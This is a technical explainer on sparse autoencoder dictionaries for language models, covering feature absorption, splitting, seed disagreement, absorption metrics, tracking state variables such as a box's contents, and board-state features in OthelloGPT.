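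This is good evidence against treating a latent as an atom just because it comes from a large dictionary, but weaker evidence that the smaller parts are the real units. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. It is also a sparse dictionary whose width somebody chose, and a different width might well have given different parts. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have found the right units, and say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

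They advise trying several widths to see which suits the task. When they measured how well a single latent could predict labels in eight datasets, the effect of width depended on the dataset, and no width was best for all eight. Wider dictionaries tend to have more absorption, but a narrow one may lack a given state variable altogether.

### Disagreement between dictionaries of the same width

Dictionaries of the same size can still learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, only 30% of the latents were shared between seeds. They found similar disagreement across several layers of three language models. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty were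 more consistent across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of activations (TopK), even at the same sparsity.

Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size and found that 94% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The gap between 30% and 94% may come from differences in method. Leask and colleagues used a smaller model and narrower dictionaries, which they trained with a sparsity penalty instead of TopK. Their matching rule is also lenient, since several latents can match the same counterpart.

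Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two common criteria for matching latents between dictionaries can disagree completely, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. Two latents can have identical decoder directions but never fire together. They can also fire on exactly the same inputs, with proportional activations, but have perpendicular decoder directions.

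When a latent splits, comparing decoder directions and comparing activations give different results. Suppose one dictionary has a single latent for L and another splits it into n parts that share its decoder direction and cover equal portions of its activity. Each part has a decoder similarity of 1 with the original, but the cosine similarity of their activations over all inputs is only 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.32 for ten. Pairwise comparisons of activations would therefore show less agreement as n grows, although the parts together match the original exactly.

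Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing all the latents at once. They weight each latent by its share of the dictionary's *energy*, the average squared activation. An algorithm then distributes the energy of each latent in one dictionary among the latents of the other, favoring pairs that fire together. In the split above, the parts together receive all of the original latent's energy. In an idealized case of absorption, the fraction of a general latent's energy that goes to the absorbing latent equals the fraction that was absorbed, which is 20% with the earlier toy rates. These results are proved only for the latents involved in isolation. In a full dictionary, the other latents can also receive some of that energy.

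The method also shows that a match can be lopsided. In a tiny model trained on children's stories, Suvorikova and colleagues compared two latents from different seeds that both fired most strongly on "mom", "dad" and "my". The second latent received 98.75% of the first's energy, but this made up only 54.76% of the second's total. An analyst who gave both latents the same label would miss that the second covers a good deal more than the first.

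They then trained dictionaries with five seeds at each of two widths, 3,072 and 6,144, on three larger models, including GPT-2 small. The strongest latents carried half of the energy and accounted for 16–29% of the total disagreement between seeds, while the weakest carried 10% of the energy and accounted for 28–40%. A main latent that fires often and strongly is therefore more likely to reappear under another seed than a weak one. But these are averages without confidence intervals, and matching energy does not show that two latents mean the same thing or have the same effect on the model's output.

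Martin-Linares and Ling looked for latents that remain important from one training run to the next. They trained a dictionary of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B and selected the latents that contributed most to the model's predictions. They then copied the encoder directions of those latents into the next round of training and froze them. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been selected in both of the last two. Because each round reused directions from the one before, these latents were not found independently in several runs.

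The simplest safeguard when tracking a state variable is to repeat the search in a dictionary trained with a second seed. If the two dictionaries give different main latents for the variable, the point at which one of those latents changes may be an artifact of training.

### Variables with many values

So far the variable has had two values, occupied and empty, but the number of characters in a line of text can take dozens of values, and neighbouring values are similar. A model might represent such a variable as a curve in activation space, with each value at its own point. Michaud and colleagues call a feature that takes up more than one dimension a *feature manifold*. They worry that a dictionary could keep adding latents for such a feature almost without end.

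They showed this with SAEs trained to reconstruct points on a circle. With four latents, each fired on a wide arc. With eight or 24, the arcs were shorter and the total loss was slightly lower. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents on the circle, even though the data contained only one feature. They call covering one feature with many latents *tiling*.

Tiling matters for the rest of the dictionary because those latents are then unavailable for rarer features. Suppose that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a common curve with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If the dictionary has found D other features, one more latent on the curve reduces the loss by an amount proportional to n^−(1+β), while a latent for the next new feature reduces it by an amount proportional to D^−(1+α). The best allocation keeps these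 reductions equal, so D grows in proportion to

n^((1+β)/(1+α)).

If β is smaller than α, the exponent is below 1 and the curve takes up a larger share of the latents as the dictionary grows. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, when the number of latents on the curve grows 10 times, the number of other features represented grows only 5.4 times. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, the most common feature was a curve and the rest were simple on-off features. A dictionary with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, and nearly all of the other 97 million latents were on the curve.

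Whether real dictionaries behave like this is an open question, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. The calculation ignores absorption and assumes that different features are perpendicular. More importantly, the tiling stopped early when they let the data vary in distance from the centre as well as in angle. A possible reason is that a latent fires when an activation reaches far enough in the latent's direction, so the range of angles it selects depends on the radius. On a circle of radius 1, a threshold of 0.97 selects points within 14 degrees of that direction. The same threshold selects everything within 61 degrees at radius 2 and nothing at radius 0.5, so a latent can no longer isolate a narrow arc. If the strength of a real variable changes from token to token, the dictionary may use only a few latents for its curve.

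Tiling would still change how an analyst has to read a many-valued variable. Suppose the model counts characters up to 80 and the dictionary divides that range evenly among eight latents, as researchers have observed in rougher form for a real character counter. No single latent's activation gives the count, so the analyst has to work out which range each latent covers and then see which one is firing. If a five-letter word takes the count from 12 to 17, the same latent fires before and after, and the update is easy to miss. If the next word takes it from 17 to 22, one latent switches off and another switches on, which looks like a much bigger event even though the model added five both times. With 80 latents, every added character would cause a switch. The apparent number of updates would depend on the width of the dictionary as well as on what the model computes.

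## How is absorption measured in language models, and how common is it?

To detect that a latent failed to fire, a researcher has to know when it should have fired. Chanin and colleagues knew this in the toy experiments because they had chosen the features themselves. For language models, they used a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. This property also provides a hierarchy of features. The word "short" always starts with S, so "the word is 'short'" is a child feature and "the word starts with S" is its parent.

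### The first-letter task

Most of the study uses Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, and its Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt gives solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". The model's accuracy is high for both short and long tokens.

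Chanin and colleagues read the residual stream at the word "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words, tested it on the rest, and ran the dictionary on the same activations. They also added back what the dictionary failed to reconstruct, so that the model's answer stayed the same until they ablated something.

To measure the effect of an ablation, they used the model's logits, the raw scores that it gives to each possible next token. If g[y] is the logit of the correct letter, the metric is

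m = g[y] − (average logit of the other 25 letters).

For example, if D has a logit of 20 and the other letters average 12, m is 8. If ablating a latent lowers m to 2, its effect is 6. Comparing the correct letter with the wrong letter that has the highest logit, instead of with the average, gave slightly higher absorption rates but almost the same pattern.

No dictionary had letter latents that classified words as well as the linear probes did. With a low L0, the latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they fired on most of the right words but also on many wrong ones. F1 was best at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though the best L0 varied by letter.

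### The latent that missed "short"

A latent can miss words because of absorption or because it is a poor detector, so Chanin and colleagues looked at what fired in its place. In the dictionary with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59 at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe detects its first letter. Latent 1085, which fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT", is active instead.

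Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short", presumably compared with latent 6510 on other words, since latent 6510 doesn't fire on "short". A latent's contribution along the probe direction is its activation multiplied by this cosine similarity, so the two differences roughly cancel out. The reconstruction of "short" therefore gets roughly the usual amount of "starts with S", but it comes from a latent that an analyst looking for S latents could easily dismiss.

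Ablating latent 1085 lowered m by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. But latent 1085 probably also carries other information about the word "short", and losing that information might have caused the drop. To rule this out, Chanin and colleagues removed the part of the latent's contribution that lies along the probe direction, then ablated the rest. This had no significant effect, so the model's answer had depended on the small S component. This is strong evidence that latent 1085 had absorbed the letter.

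Another experiment tested whether switching off the main latent for the true letter and switching on the main latent for a different letter would change the model's answer. With the best dictionaries at layers 7–9, this changed the answers substantially on average, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorbing latents that still carried the true letter could produce this variation, though the experiment doesn't show that they did.

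### From one case to a rate

To count such cases across many dictionaries, Chanin and colleagues defined an *absorption rate*, which they calculate in five steps:

1. Find the main latents for a letter with the splitting test described earlier, so that an ordinary split into upper-case and lower-case latents doesn't count as a failure.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 of them, take a random sample of 200.
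3. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on those words, using integrated gradients, a faster approximation that adds up gradients along a path.
4. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

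Suppose the probe is right about 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those misses meet the conditions in step 4. The absorption rate is then 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The other 60 misses also lower the main latents' recall, but this test doesn't show that absorption caused them.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting cases, but say the exact values matter little. Most of the absorbing latents they found have a cosine similarity between 0.05 and 0.15, so any cutoff between 0 and 0.05 should give similar results. They also expect a required lead in ablation effect of anywhere from 0.5 to 3.0 to work as well as 1.0.

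"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model dictionary tested, including hundreds of public ones and several trained for the paper on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries and showed no obvious pattern by layer. It also varied widely depending on which first letter was tested, so a single overall percentage would mean little.

They consider the rate an underestimate because it includes only the clearest cases. It excludes words with partial absorption, because the main latent still fires, and words where two latents carry the letter equally, because neither has the required lead.

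The test also stops working after layer 17. Around layer 18, attention heads copy the first letter from the word to the position where the model gives its answer. Erasing the letter at the word then has little effect, even if an absorbing latent is active there. Chanin and colleagues believe absorption continues in the last eight layers, but this test can't detect it.

### How SAEBench changed the measure

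Karvonen and colleagues wanted a measure for SAEBench that would work at any layer, so they replaced ablation with projection. For each word that the linear probe classifies correctly, they calculate how much each latent adds to the reconstruction along the probe direction. Let M be the total from the main latents and O the total from all other latents that add a positive amount. If M is less than the amount in the model's own activation, then

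absorption score = O / (O + M).

Otherwise the score is zero. SAEBench averages the scores over all correctly classified words and reports one minus the average, so higher is better.

This version also counts cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorption. In some dictionaries, Karvonen and colleagues found that most cases were of these kinds, which supports the view that the original rate is too low. The two measures give quite different results for four illustrative words, where the amounts are shares of the letter's direction in the model's activation:

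| What happens | Main latents supply | Other latents supply | Absorbed under the original test? | SAEBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent takes over | 0 | 1.00 from one latent | Yes | 1.00 |
| The main latent fires weakly | 0.22 | 0.78 from one latent | No | 0.78 |
| Two latents take over equally | 0 | 0.50 from each | No | 1.00 |
| Many latents overlap slightly with the letter | 0.80 | 0.005 from each of 40 | No | 0.20 |

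The last row suggests that SAEBench can err in the other direction, by overstating absorption. The method has settings to exclude latents that contribute little or align poorly with the probe, but the benchmark's values for these settings exclude nothing. The benchmark counts every positive overlap, however small, and ignores negative ones, so accidental overlaps can't cancel out. A dictionary could therefore get a noticeable absorption score even if no specific latent had absorbed the letter feature.

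The two figures are therefore not interchangeable. An original rate of 10% means that another latent has clearly taken over from the main ones for one word in ten. An average SAEBench score of 10% could mean the same, or it could mean that latents other than the main ones supply a tenth of the first-letter signal for every word.

Projection also doesn't provide causal evidence, because it shows that a latent adds the letter's direction to the reconstruction but not that the model uses that direction. However, researchers can apply it throughout a model. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) used it at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B to test whether existing dictionaries still work after pruning removes some of the model's weights.

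### Which dictionaries absorb more

Karvonen and colleagues used their measure to compare seven types of SAE. Their main results come from dictionaries with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The standard ReLU type had the highest absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once, had the lowest, at least for L0 values in the usual range.

Among the other types, good reconstruction did not guarantee low absorption. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, preserved the model's predictions better than P-annealing SAEs, which gradually change the sparsity penalty during training. But Gated SAEs consistently had more absorption. Choosing a dictionary by its reconstruction error could therefore make a general property harder to track.

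Absorption increased with width in all seven types, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It also increased with width in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,000 to a million latents, for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A higher L0 reduced absorption. Accidental overlaps are unlikely to explain this effect, because a higher L0 means more active latents that could overlap with the letter.

Both measures show more absorption in wider and sparser dictionaries, even though one undercounts cases and the other probably overcounts them. This trend is therefore better supported than any particular percentage. However, the results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, showed substantially different patterns. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model of that size represents concepts such as spelling less robustly, which would make it a poor test of whether a dictionary can find those concepts.

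Small differences in score between types of SAE may be noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated several SAEBench tests on the same dictionary with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the average score for the most stable tests and 23% for one of the others. He left out the absorption test because it measures one specific failure rather than overall quality, so his audit doesn't estimate how noisy absorption scores are.

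### Newer models and dictionaries

Several papers from 2026 extend the evidence beyond the original Gemma-2 study. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. More data did not consistently reduce absorption, and dictionaries trained on less data often did better than those trained on all of it. We would expect this from the earlier derivation, because more data improves the estimate of the loss but doesn't make the loss penalize absorption.

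Zhang and colleagues, in work on convex hulls, measured absorption in ReLU and TopK dictionaries and again found more of it in wider and sparser ones. They also found a different problem that at first resembles absorption. In ReLU dictionaries with an L0 below about 50, the best latents for a letter fired on only 9–70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the missing ones. These dictionaries had no latent that represented the letter. *Tree SAE* (2026), a paper on hierarchical dictionaries, counts a latent as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4, a threshold intended to exclude such cases.

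The method can also be used beyond spelling. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a version of it to families of concepts in dictionaries for GPT-2.

The dictionaries have also changed. Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, uses a Matryoshka loss, according to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), a paper on instability in SAEs. An analyst therefore can't use absorption rates from the original Gemma Scope dictionaries to predict how much absorption to expect in the newer ones.

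### What a test for state variables would need

All the first-letter results concern a fixed property of a word. "Short" starts with S wherever it appears, but "box" can refer to an occupied box in one sentence and an empty one in the next. The first-letter task can show that a general latent misses cases. Because a word's first letter never changes, the task can't show whether the latent changes at the right time or which component changed it.

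The rates also weight every word in the model's vocabulary equally, regardless of how often people use it. Absorption saves more activation when the child feature is common, so common words may be more likely to have absorbing latents. If 5% of the S words in the vocabulary have absorbing latents, but those words make up 30% of the S words in ordinary text, the main latent will miss 30% of the S words in that text. The same could happen with a state variable if the box usually holds one of a few common objects.

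A test for "the box is occupied" would need a label at every token. A program that generates the stories and tracks the box can easily supply these labels, except around the point where the box's state changes. In "Maria takes the apple out of the box", the model might reasonably switch from "occupied" to "empty" at "takes", at "out" or at the end of the sentence. It would be better to leave these tokens out of the recall score and use them to study timing. The results should count failures by story as well as by token, because an apple latent that replaces the main latent for 40 tokens in a row is one failure, not 40 independent ones.

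Researchers would need to check that the linear probe's direction has a causal effect on the model before concluding that the dictionary is at fault. Chanin and colleagues could rely on Gemma-2-2B to identify first letters, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that a model may not keep a running record of a box's contents at all. One check is to shift the residual stream along the probe's direction from "occupied" to "empty" and see whether the model then answers that the box is empty. Researchers would have to try several layers and positions, since a failed intervention may only mean that attention has already copied the value elsewhere. If no intervention works, they have no evidence that the model uses the direction, and a latent's failure to activate is weak evidence of a fault in the dictionary.

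Finally, researchers would have to sort the main latent's misses by context, including the object in the box and the time since the last change. Suppose the latent misses 30% of the tokens where the box is occupied, and nearly all the misses are in stories about apples. That would suggest absorption, and researchers could test the apple latent as Chanin and colleagues tested latent 1085, by ablating it with and without its "occupied" component. If the misses are spread evenly over all objects, the main latent may be a poor match for occupancy, like the weak letter latents that Zhang and colleagues found. If misses become more common as the story goes on, the model's representation of occupancy may be fading, in which case the signal along the probe's direction should weaken too.

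## Why does one variable look different from one context to the next?

A box can fill and empty several times in one story. If a latent for "the box is occupied" fails to activate on some tokens while the box is occupied, an analyst who reads it token by token will wrongly conclude that the box emptied and refilled.

### A box that seems to empty itself

Here is a ten-token log, counting periods as tokens: "Box gets apple. The apple stays. Emptied." The apple is in the box from token 3 to token 8. The calculation that follows uses invented numbers, not measurements.

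Suppose the dictionary has a main latent for "occupied" and an absorbing latent that fires on the word "apple" when the apple is in a box. The main latent's decoder column points along the "occupied" direction. The apple latent's column has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with that direction, but the latent fires twice as strongly.

| Token | Word | Occupied? | Main latent | Apple latent | Total along "occupied" |
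|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Box | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | gets | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | apple | yes | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | . | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | The | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | apple | yes | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 7 | stays | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | . | yes | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 9 | Emptied | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | . | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state changes twice, at tokens 3 and 9, but the main latent changes four times, switching on at token 4, off at 6, on at 7 and off at 9.

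The error also affects estimates of how long the state lasts. The box is occupied at six tokens and remains occupied one token later in five of those cases, so the estimated chance that the state persists is 5/6. The main latent fires at four tokens and fires again at the next token in only two of those cases, so its estimate is 2/4. If the chance p is the same at every token, the state lasts 1/(1 − p) tokens on average. The estimated duration is therefore six tokens using the true state and two using the main latent.

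The last column restores the true history. It multiplies each latent's activation by the cosine similarity between its decoder column and the "occupied" direction, then adds the results:

total = Σ f_i (v · d_i)

Here f_i is the activation of latent i, d_i is its decoder column, and v is the "occupied" direction. Both d_i and v have length one. Karvonen and colleagues use the same kind of projection in their absorption score.

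If the sum includes every latent, it equals the output of a linear probe along v applied to the reconstruction, apart from a constant. Computing the sum requires knowing v in advance, usually from labeled examples, and an analyst who has v could follow the state without the dictionary. The dictionary adds the breakdown into separate terms, which shows that the apple latent supplied the signal at tokens 3 and 6.

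There is some evidence from real models that activations can keep pointing along a latent's direction after the latent stops firing. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how far activations in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B pointed along a latent's decoder direction in the tokens after it fired. Their score is the fraction of the rise above average at firing that remains some tokens later. For example, if the average is 2, the value at firing is 10 and the value five tokens later is 6, the score is 0.5. Scores fell more slowly in natural documents than in documents assembled from unrelated sentences.

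A latent may have fired again at those later tokens, so the score alone doesn't show that its direction persists while the latent is inactive. In a more telling second experiment, Luo and colleagues added each latent's earlier activation, with a fitted weight, to the reconstruction of a later token. This reduced the error only when the earlier activations came from the same document, so the ordinary code had left out some information that persisted in the model. In such cases even the total over all latents would be too low, and the analyst would have to compare it with the model's own activation.

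Training does nothing to discourage flicker, because the sparsity penalty treats each token separately. A latent that fires at tokens 4, 5, 7 and 8 gets the same penalty as one that fires equally strongly at four tokens in a row. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) shows that this amounts to assuming that the latents at each token are independent of those at other tokens.

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) assumes instead that high-level properties such as meaning and intent stay constant throughout a sequence, while low-level ones vary by token. The state of a box fits neither description because it should stay constant for a while and then change abruptly.

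### Why updates may be especially exposed

In the example, the main latent does not fire on the token at which the apple arrives. There is reason to expect the same in real dictionaries, because "someone has just put the apple in the box" implies "the box is occupied", which makes the event a child feature and the state its parent. If the event has its own latent, sparse training favors a solution in which that latent also supplies the "occupied" direction and the main latent does not fire at the token of the update. Events are likely to have their own latents, because writers describe them in recurring phrases such as "put in" and "added to".

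This is a prediction from the mechanism, and nobody appears to have tested it.

This explanation leads to some specific predictions that can be tested. Taking the apple out implies "empty", not "occupied", so the removal is not a child of the "occupied" state. The "occupied" latent should therefore start firing late but stop on time. If the dictionary also has a latent for "empty", that one should start late after a removal, leaving a short gap in which neither latent fires. And if Maria adds a pear to a box that already holds an apple, the "occupied" latent could briefly stop firing, which would make the box look empty even though it holds both fruits.

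Ordinary accuracy scores could easily fail to show this. If the box stays occupied for 100 tokens and the event latent absorbs only the first, the main latent's recall is 99%, yet every arrival appears one token late. The splitting test that Chanin and colleagues use would not flag the event latent either, because it flags an extra latent only if that latent recovers more than about 6% of the true cases. A single token is a smaller share than that when the state lasts longer than about 17 tokens.

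Real events don't always lead to the state they seem to imply. For example, an apple can go into a box and roll straight out again. Because of such exceptions, the main latent may fire weakly at an update rather than not at all, as it did in the toy experiment where the child feature sometimes appeared without its parent.

The closest evidence comes from *Beyond a Bag of Features*, which compares the latents that fire on a noun with and without adjectives, as in "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Across 200 such phrases with up to five adjectives each, adding adjectives typically turned off 20–60% of the latents that had fired on the bare noun, and the share rose with each added adjective.

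Absorption could explain the lost latents, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel, but Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed the same trend. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents fired when the researchers applied the same encoder to earlier layers. Some of these properties may therefore have faded from the model's activation by the layer under study, in which case their absence from the dictionary's output is accurate.

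Before the activation function, most of the lost latents that had fired earlier had an encoder output near zero at the noun, and few had a strongly negative one. These near-zero outputs could still reflect absorption, because complete absorption in Chanin and colleagues' proof also brings the main latent's output to exactly zero. But a silent latent doesn't prove absorption, so to test the prediction about updates, researchers would also have to find a latent that supplies the missing direction.

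### When another latent carries the same value

Splitting produces longer gaps. Suppose one latent fires for occupied boxes in stories and another fires for occupied boxes in inventory lists. An analyst who searches only stories will find the story latent and may measure a recall of 100%. In a document with 60 tokens of story followed by 40 tokens of inventory, all about the same full box, that latent's recall drops to 60%, and the box seems to become empty at the first line of the list. Adding up the decoder shares would again restore the true history, provided the sum includes the list latent.

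A variable can also be divided between contexts that differ less obviously than stories and lists. Lubana and colleagues prove that a dictionary must sometimes use different sets of latents for almost identical activations if it reconstructs its inputs well but can use no more latents at once than the activations have dimensions in that region. In the two language models they studied, activations occupied more dimensions as the text went on, while a standard SAE assumes the same sparsity throughout. A main latent might therefore drop out more often late in a long story.

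A TopK dictionary has a related problem even without such a shortage. It keeps a fixed number of latents active, so when one switches on, another must switch off. At a token where many latents have strong activations, a weakly active "occupied" latent could be switched off even if the stronger ones have nothing to do with the box.

The codes of standard SAEs seem to follow the current word more than the wider situation. Lubana and colleagues split activations from Gemma-2-2B into a slow-changing and a fast-changing part with equal energy, then compared both with the codes of three types of SAE. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the codes scored 0.35–0.37 with the slow part and 0.54 with the fast part. When they grouped the tokens of a story by their codes, the groups tended to contain similar words from different scenes instead of different words from the same scene. These results describe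 whole codes, so a few latents could still be steady among many that follow individual words.

A latent can also be unreliable within one kind of text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected passages on which a latent fired, had a language model write similar ones, and measured the latent's sensitivity, which is how often it fired on the new passages. Among the 1,347 latents they tested that had high interpretability scores in a million-latent Gemma Scope dictionary, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of a sample of missed passages as indistinguishable from the real examples, so bad imitations don't explain the result. Sensitivity also fell, on average, as dictionaries got wider.

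Unreliable latents were a small minority here, but the test is poorly suited to state variables. The example passages included only ten tokens on either side of the token where the latent fired, and Tian and colleagues excluded latents that often stopped firing on the shortened text. A latent that depends on something Maria did 40 tokens earlier would probably be excluded. A split latent, such as one for occupied boxes in stories, could also get a perfect score because it only has to fire on more stories.

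### When the trace may be right

An irregular trace can also accurately reflect what the model is doing, because the model may have no running record of the box.

At the end of a story, Tang and colleagues could recover the contents of only the box in question, so they also looked for a record of box contents earlier in the text. They trained classifiers to read a box's contents so far at each point where its number appeared in a description of an operation. For CodeLlama-13B, the classifiers gave the right answer for 88% of the mentioned objects. But they found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and about seven in eight of their "present" answers were wrong. Most objects are in other boxes, so a classifier can score well by nearly always answering "absent".

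They then checked whether the model works through the operations in order, layer by layer, once it reaches the question. If it did, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. Instead, both were most readable in about the same layers, which suggests that the model processes the operations in parallel.

Tang and colleagues also traced how the model answers when a story puts a new object in a box. They replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from a different story and watched the effect on the answer. The heads that mattered formed a chain:

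1. At the earlier mention of the box, some heads pick up the object's position in the order of objects.
2. At the box number in the question, other heads fetch that position from the earlier mention.
3. At the last token, a group of heads in the middle layers receives the position, and a group in later layers uses it to find the object and raise its score.

What passes along this chain is a pointer to an object. None of these steps requires a record that the box is occupied.

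The model's errors are consistent with this. When a peach was removed from one box and then put in another, CodeLlama-13B left the peach out of the new box in 62% of examples, as if the removal still applied. Llama-3.1-70B did so in only 1%, so it must use the order of events to some extent, although the classifiers found no full record in that model either.

The evidence is limited because most of the experiments used prompts on which Llama-3.1-70B did poorly. After one operation on the box, it named exactly the right contents only 29% of the time, compared with 91% when the prompt included two solved examples. A model that is better at the task might keep a record, but the layer-by-layer test included only stories that Llama got right.

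A model like this could look like an extreme case of absorption when viewed through a dictionary. Latents would fire when an object goes into the box, stop, and fire again at the question. Researchers can distinguish this from absorption by training a probe on the model's own activations at the tokens in between. If absorption is responsible, the probe should still detect "occupied" there, and other latents should supply its direction. If the model keeps no record, the probe should fail. A failed linear probe isn't conclusive, though, because the model could store the state in a form that a linear probe can't read.

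*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) gives a general reason to take this possibility seriously. Attention is very good at retrieving earlier tokens, but retrieval is different from maintaining a state and revising it step by step. The paper adds that models without proper state tracking can switch back and forth between interpretations, for example of an ambiguous word. A flickering latent might then accurately reflect what the model represents. Researchers could cut the story off at each token and ask the model whether the box is occupied. If the answers flicker along with the latent, the model itself is inconsistent. Steady answers would be harder to interpret, since the model may look up the facts only when asked.

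When the text is ambiguous, the model may represent a probability instead of a yes or no. For example, "Maria reached into the box and walked away" doesn't make clear whether she took the apple inside. If the model assigns a 30% chance that she did, the "occupied" signal might fall from 1.0 to 0.7, and a latent with a threshold of 0.8 would switch off. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites earlier work which found that transformers trained on simple random processes represent the probabilities of the possible hidden states in a form that a linear probe can read.

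Absorption leaves the total along the "occupied" direction unchanged and produces gaps that depend on which object or event the text mentions, whereas uncertainty lowers the total whatever the object. To tell the two apart, researchers could write some pairs of stories that differ only in how clearly they describe the removal, and others that differ only in the object.

A dictionary can also make the model seem to misread a text. Lubana and colleagues tested this with sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Earlier work had shown that language models can parse such sentences, but the SAE codes grouped the words according to the misleading reading. Lubana and colleagues' own method, which separates out the part of an activation that is predictable from earlier tokens, recovered the correct reading.

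The model may represent the same state differently in different contexts. Cao and colleagues describe an example from Vafa and colleagues' work on models of Othello. A model trained on championship games could predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both openings led to the same board. Tang and colleagues cite evidence that language models link objects to places through at least three mechanisms, whose roles vary with context.

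A model can process a variable through different mechanisms in two contexts and still represent it in much the same way. CodeLlama-13B uses largely separate sets of early attention heads for "the peach is in Box 1" and "put the watch into Box 1", but the positions of both objects reach the later heads through much the same directions in the residual stream.

A probe can help show whether the model represents the variable differently in each context or the dictionary has split one representation among several latents. If a probe trained on stories also works on inventory lists, the model probably uses a shared direction that the dictionary has split. If it doesn't, the difference may lie in the model. But the probe might also fail because it learned words that are common only in stories, so researchers should also shift the activations for a list along the story probe's direction and see whether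 the model's answer changes.

Finally, the latent may be right and the probe wrong. Tang and colleagues found that a probe can read a "removed" tag at the box number, although the model doesn't use it there. That signal weakened with each further operation in the story. The signal at the object's name, which does affect the answer, stayed almost perfectly readable once they excluded stories that moved objects between boxes. An analyst who trusted the box-number probe would wrongly conclude that the model was gradually losing the information about the removal.

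The tokens to examine are those where the probe and the main latent disagree. If shifting the activation along the probe's direction at those tokens changes the model's answer, the latent has probably missed something. If the answer doesn't change, and the latent's inactivity is consistent with the model's later output about the box, the probe is more likely wrong.

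## What do dictionaries recover when the true state is known?

A program can replay the moves of a board game and list what is on every square, whereas people can disagree about what a model should represent at each token of a story about a box. Researchers have therefore trained small transformers on games, mazes and random processes, and compared the dictionaries for those models with the exact state. The dictionaries look much better when a variable can be read from all the latents together than when one latent has to track it alone.

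### One latent per square

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change owner. A disc can therefore change owner several times without the transcript mentioning its square again, so the owner of the disc on a given square is a good example of a state variable.

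OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer that learned to predict legal moves from earlier moves. It is never given the board, yet linear probes on its activations can classify each square as empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "theirs" with about 99% accuracy.

Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, looked for single latents that detect the state of a board square. They trained their own OthelloGPT and an SAE with 1,024 latents on its layer 6. A latent passed if its AUROC for some state of some square was above 0.9. AUROC is the chance that the latent fires more strongly on a random position with the property than on a random position without it. Linear probes passed for 180 of the 192 square states, but latents passed for only nine. All nine detected empty squares, the easy case because it depends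 only on whether anyone has played there. Among squares that can change owner, the best latent for "mine" or "theirs" reached an AUROC of 0.83.

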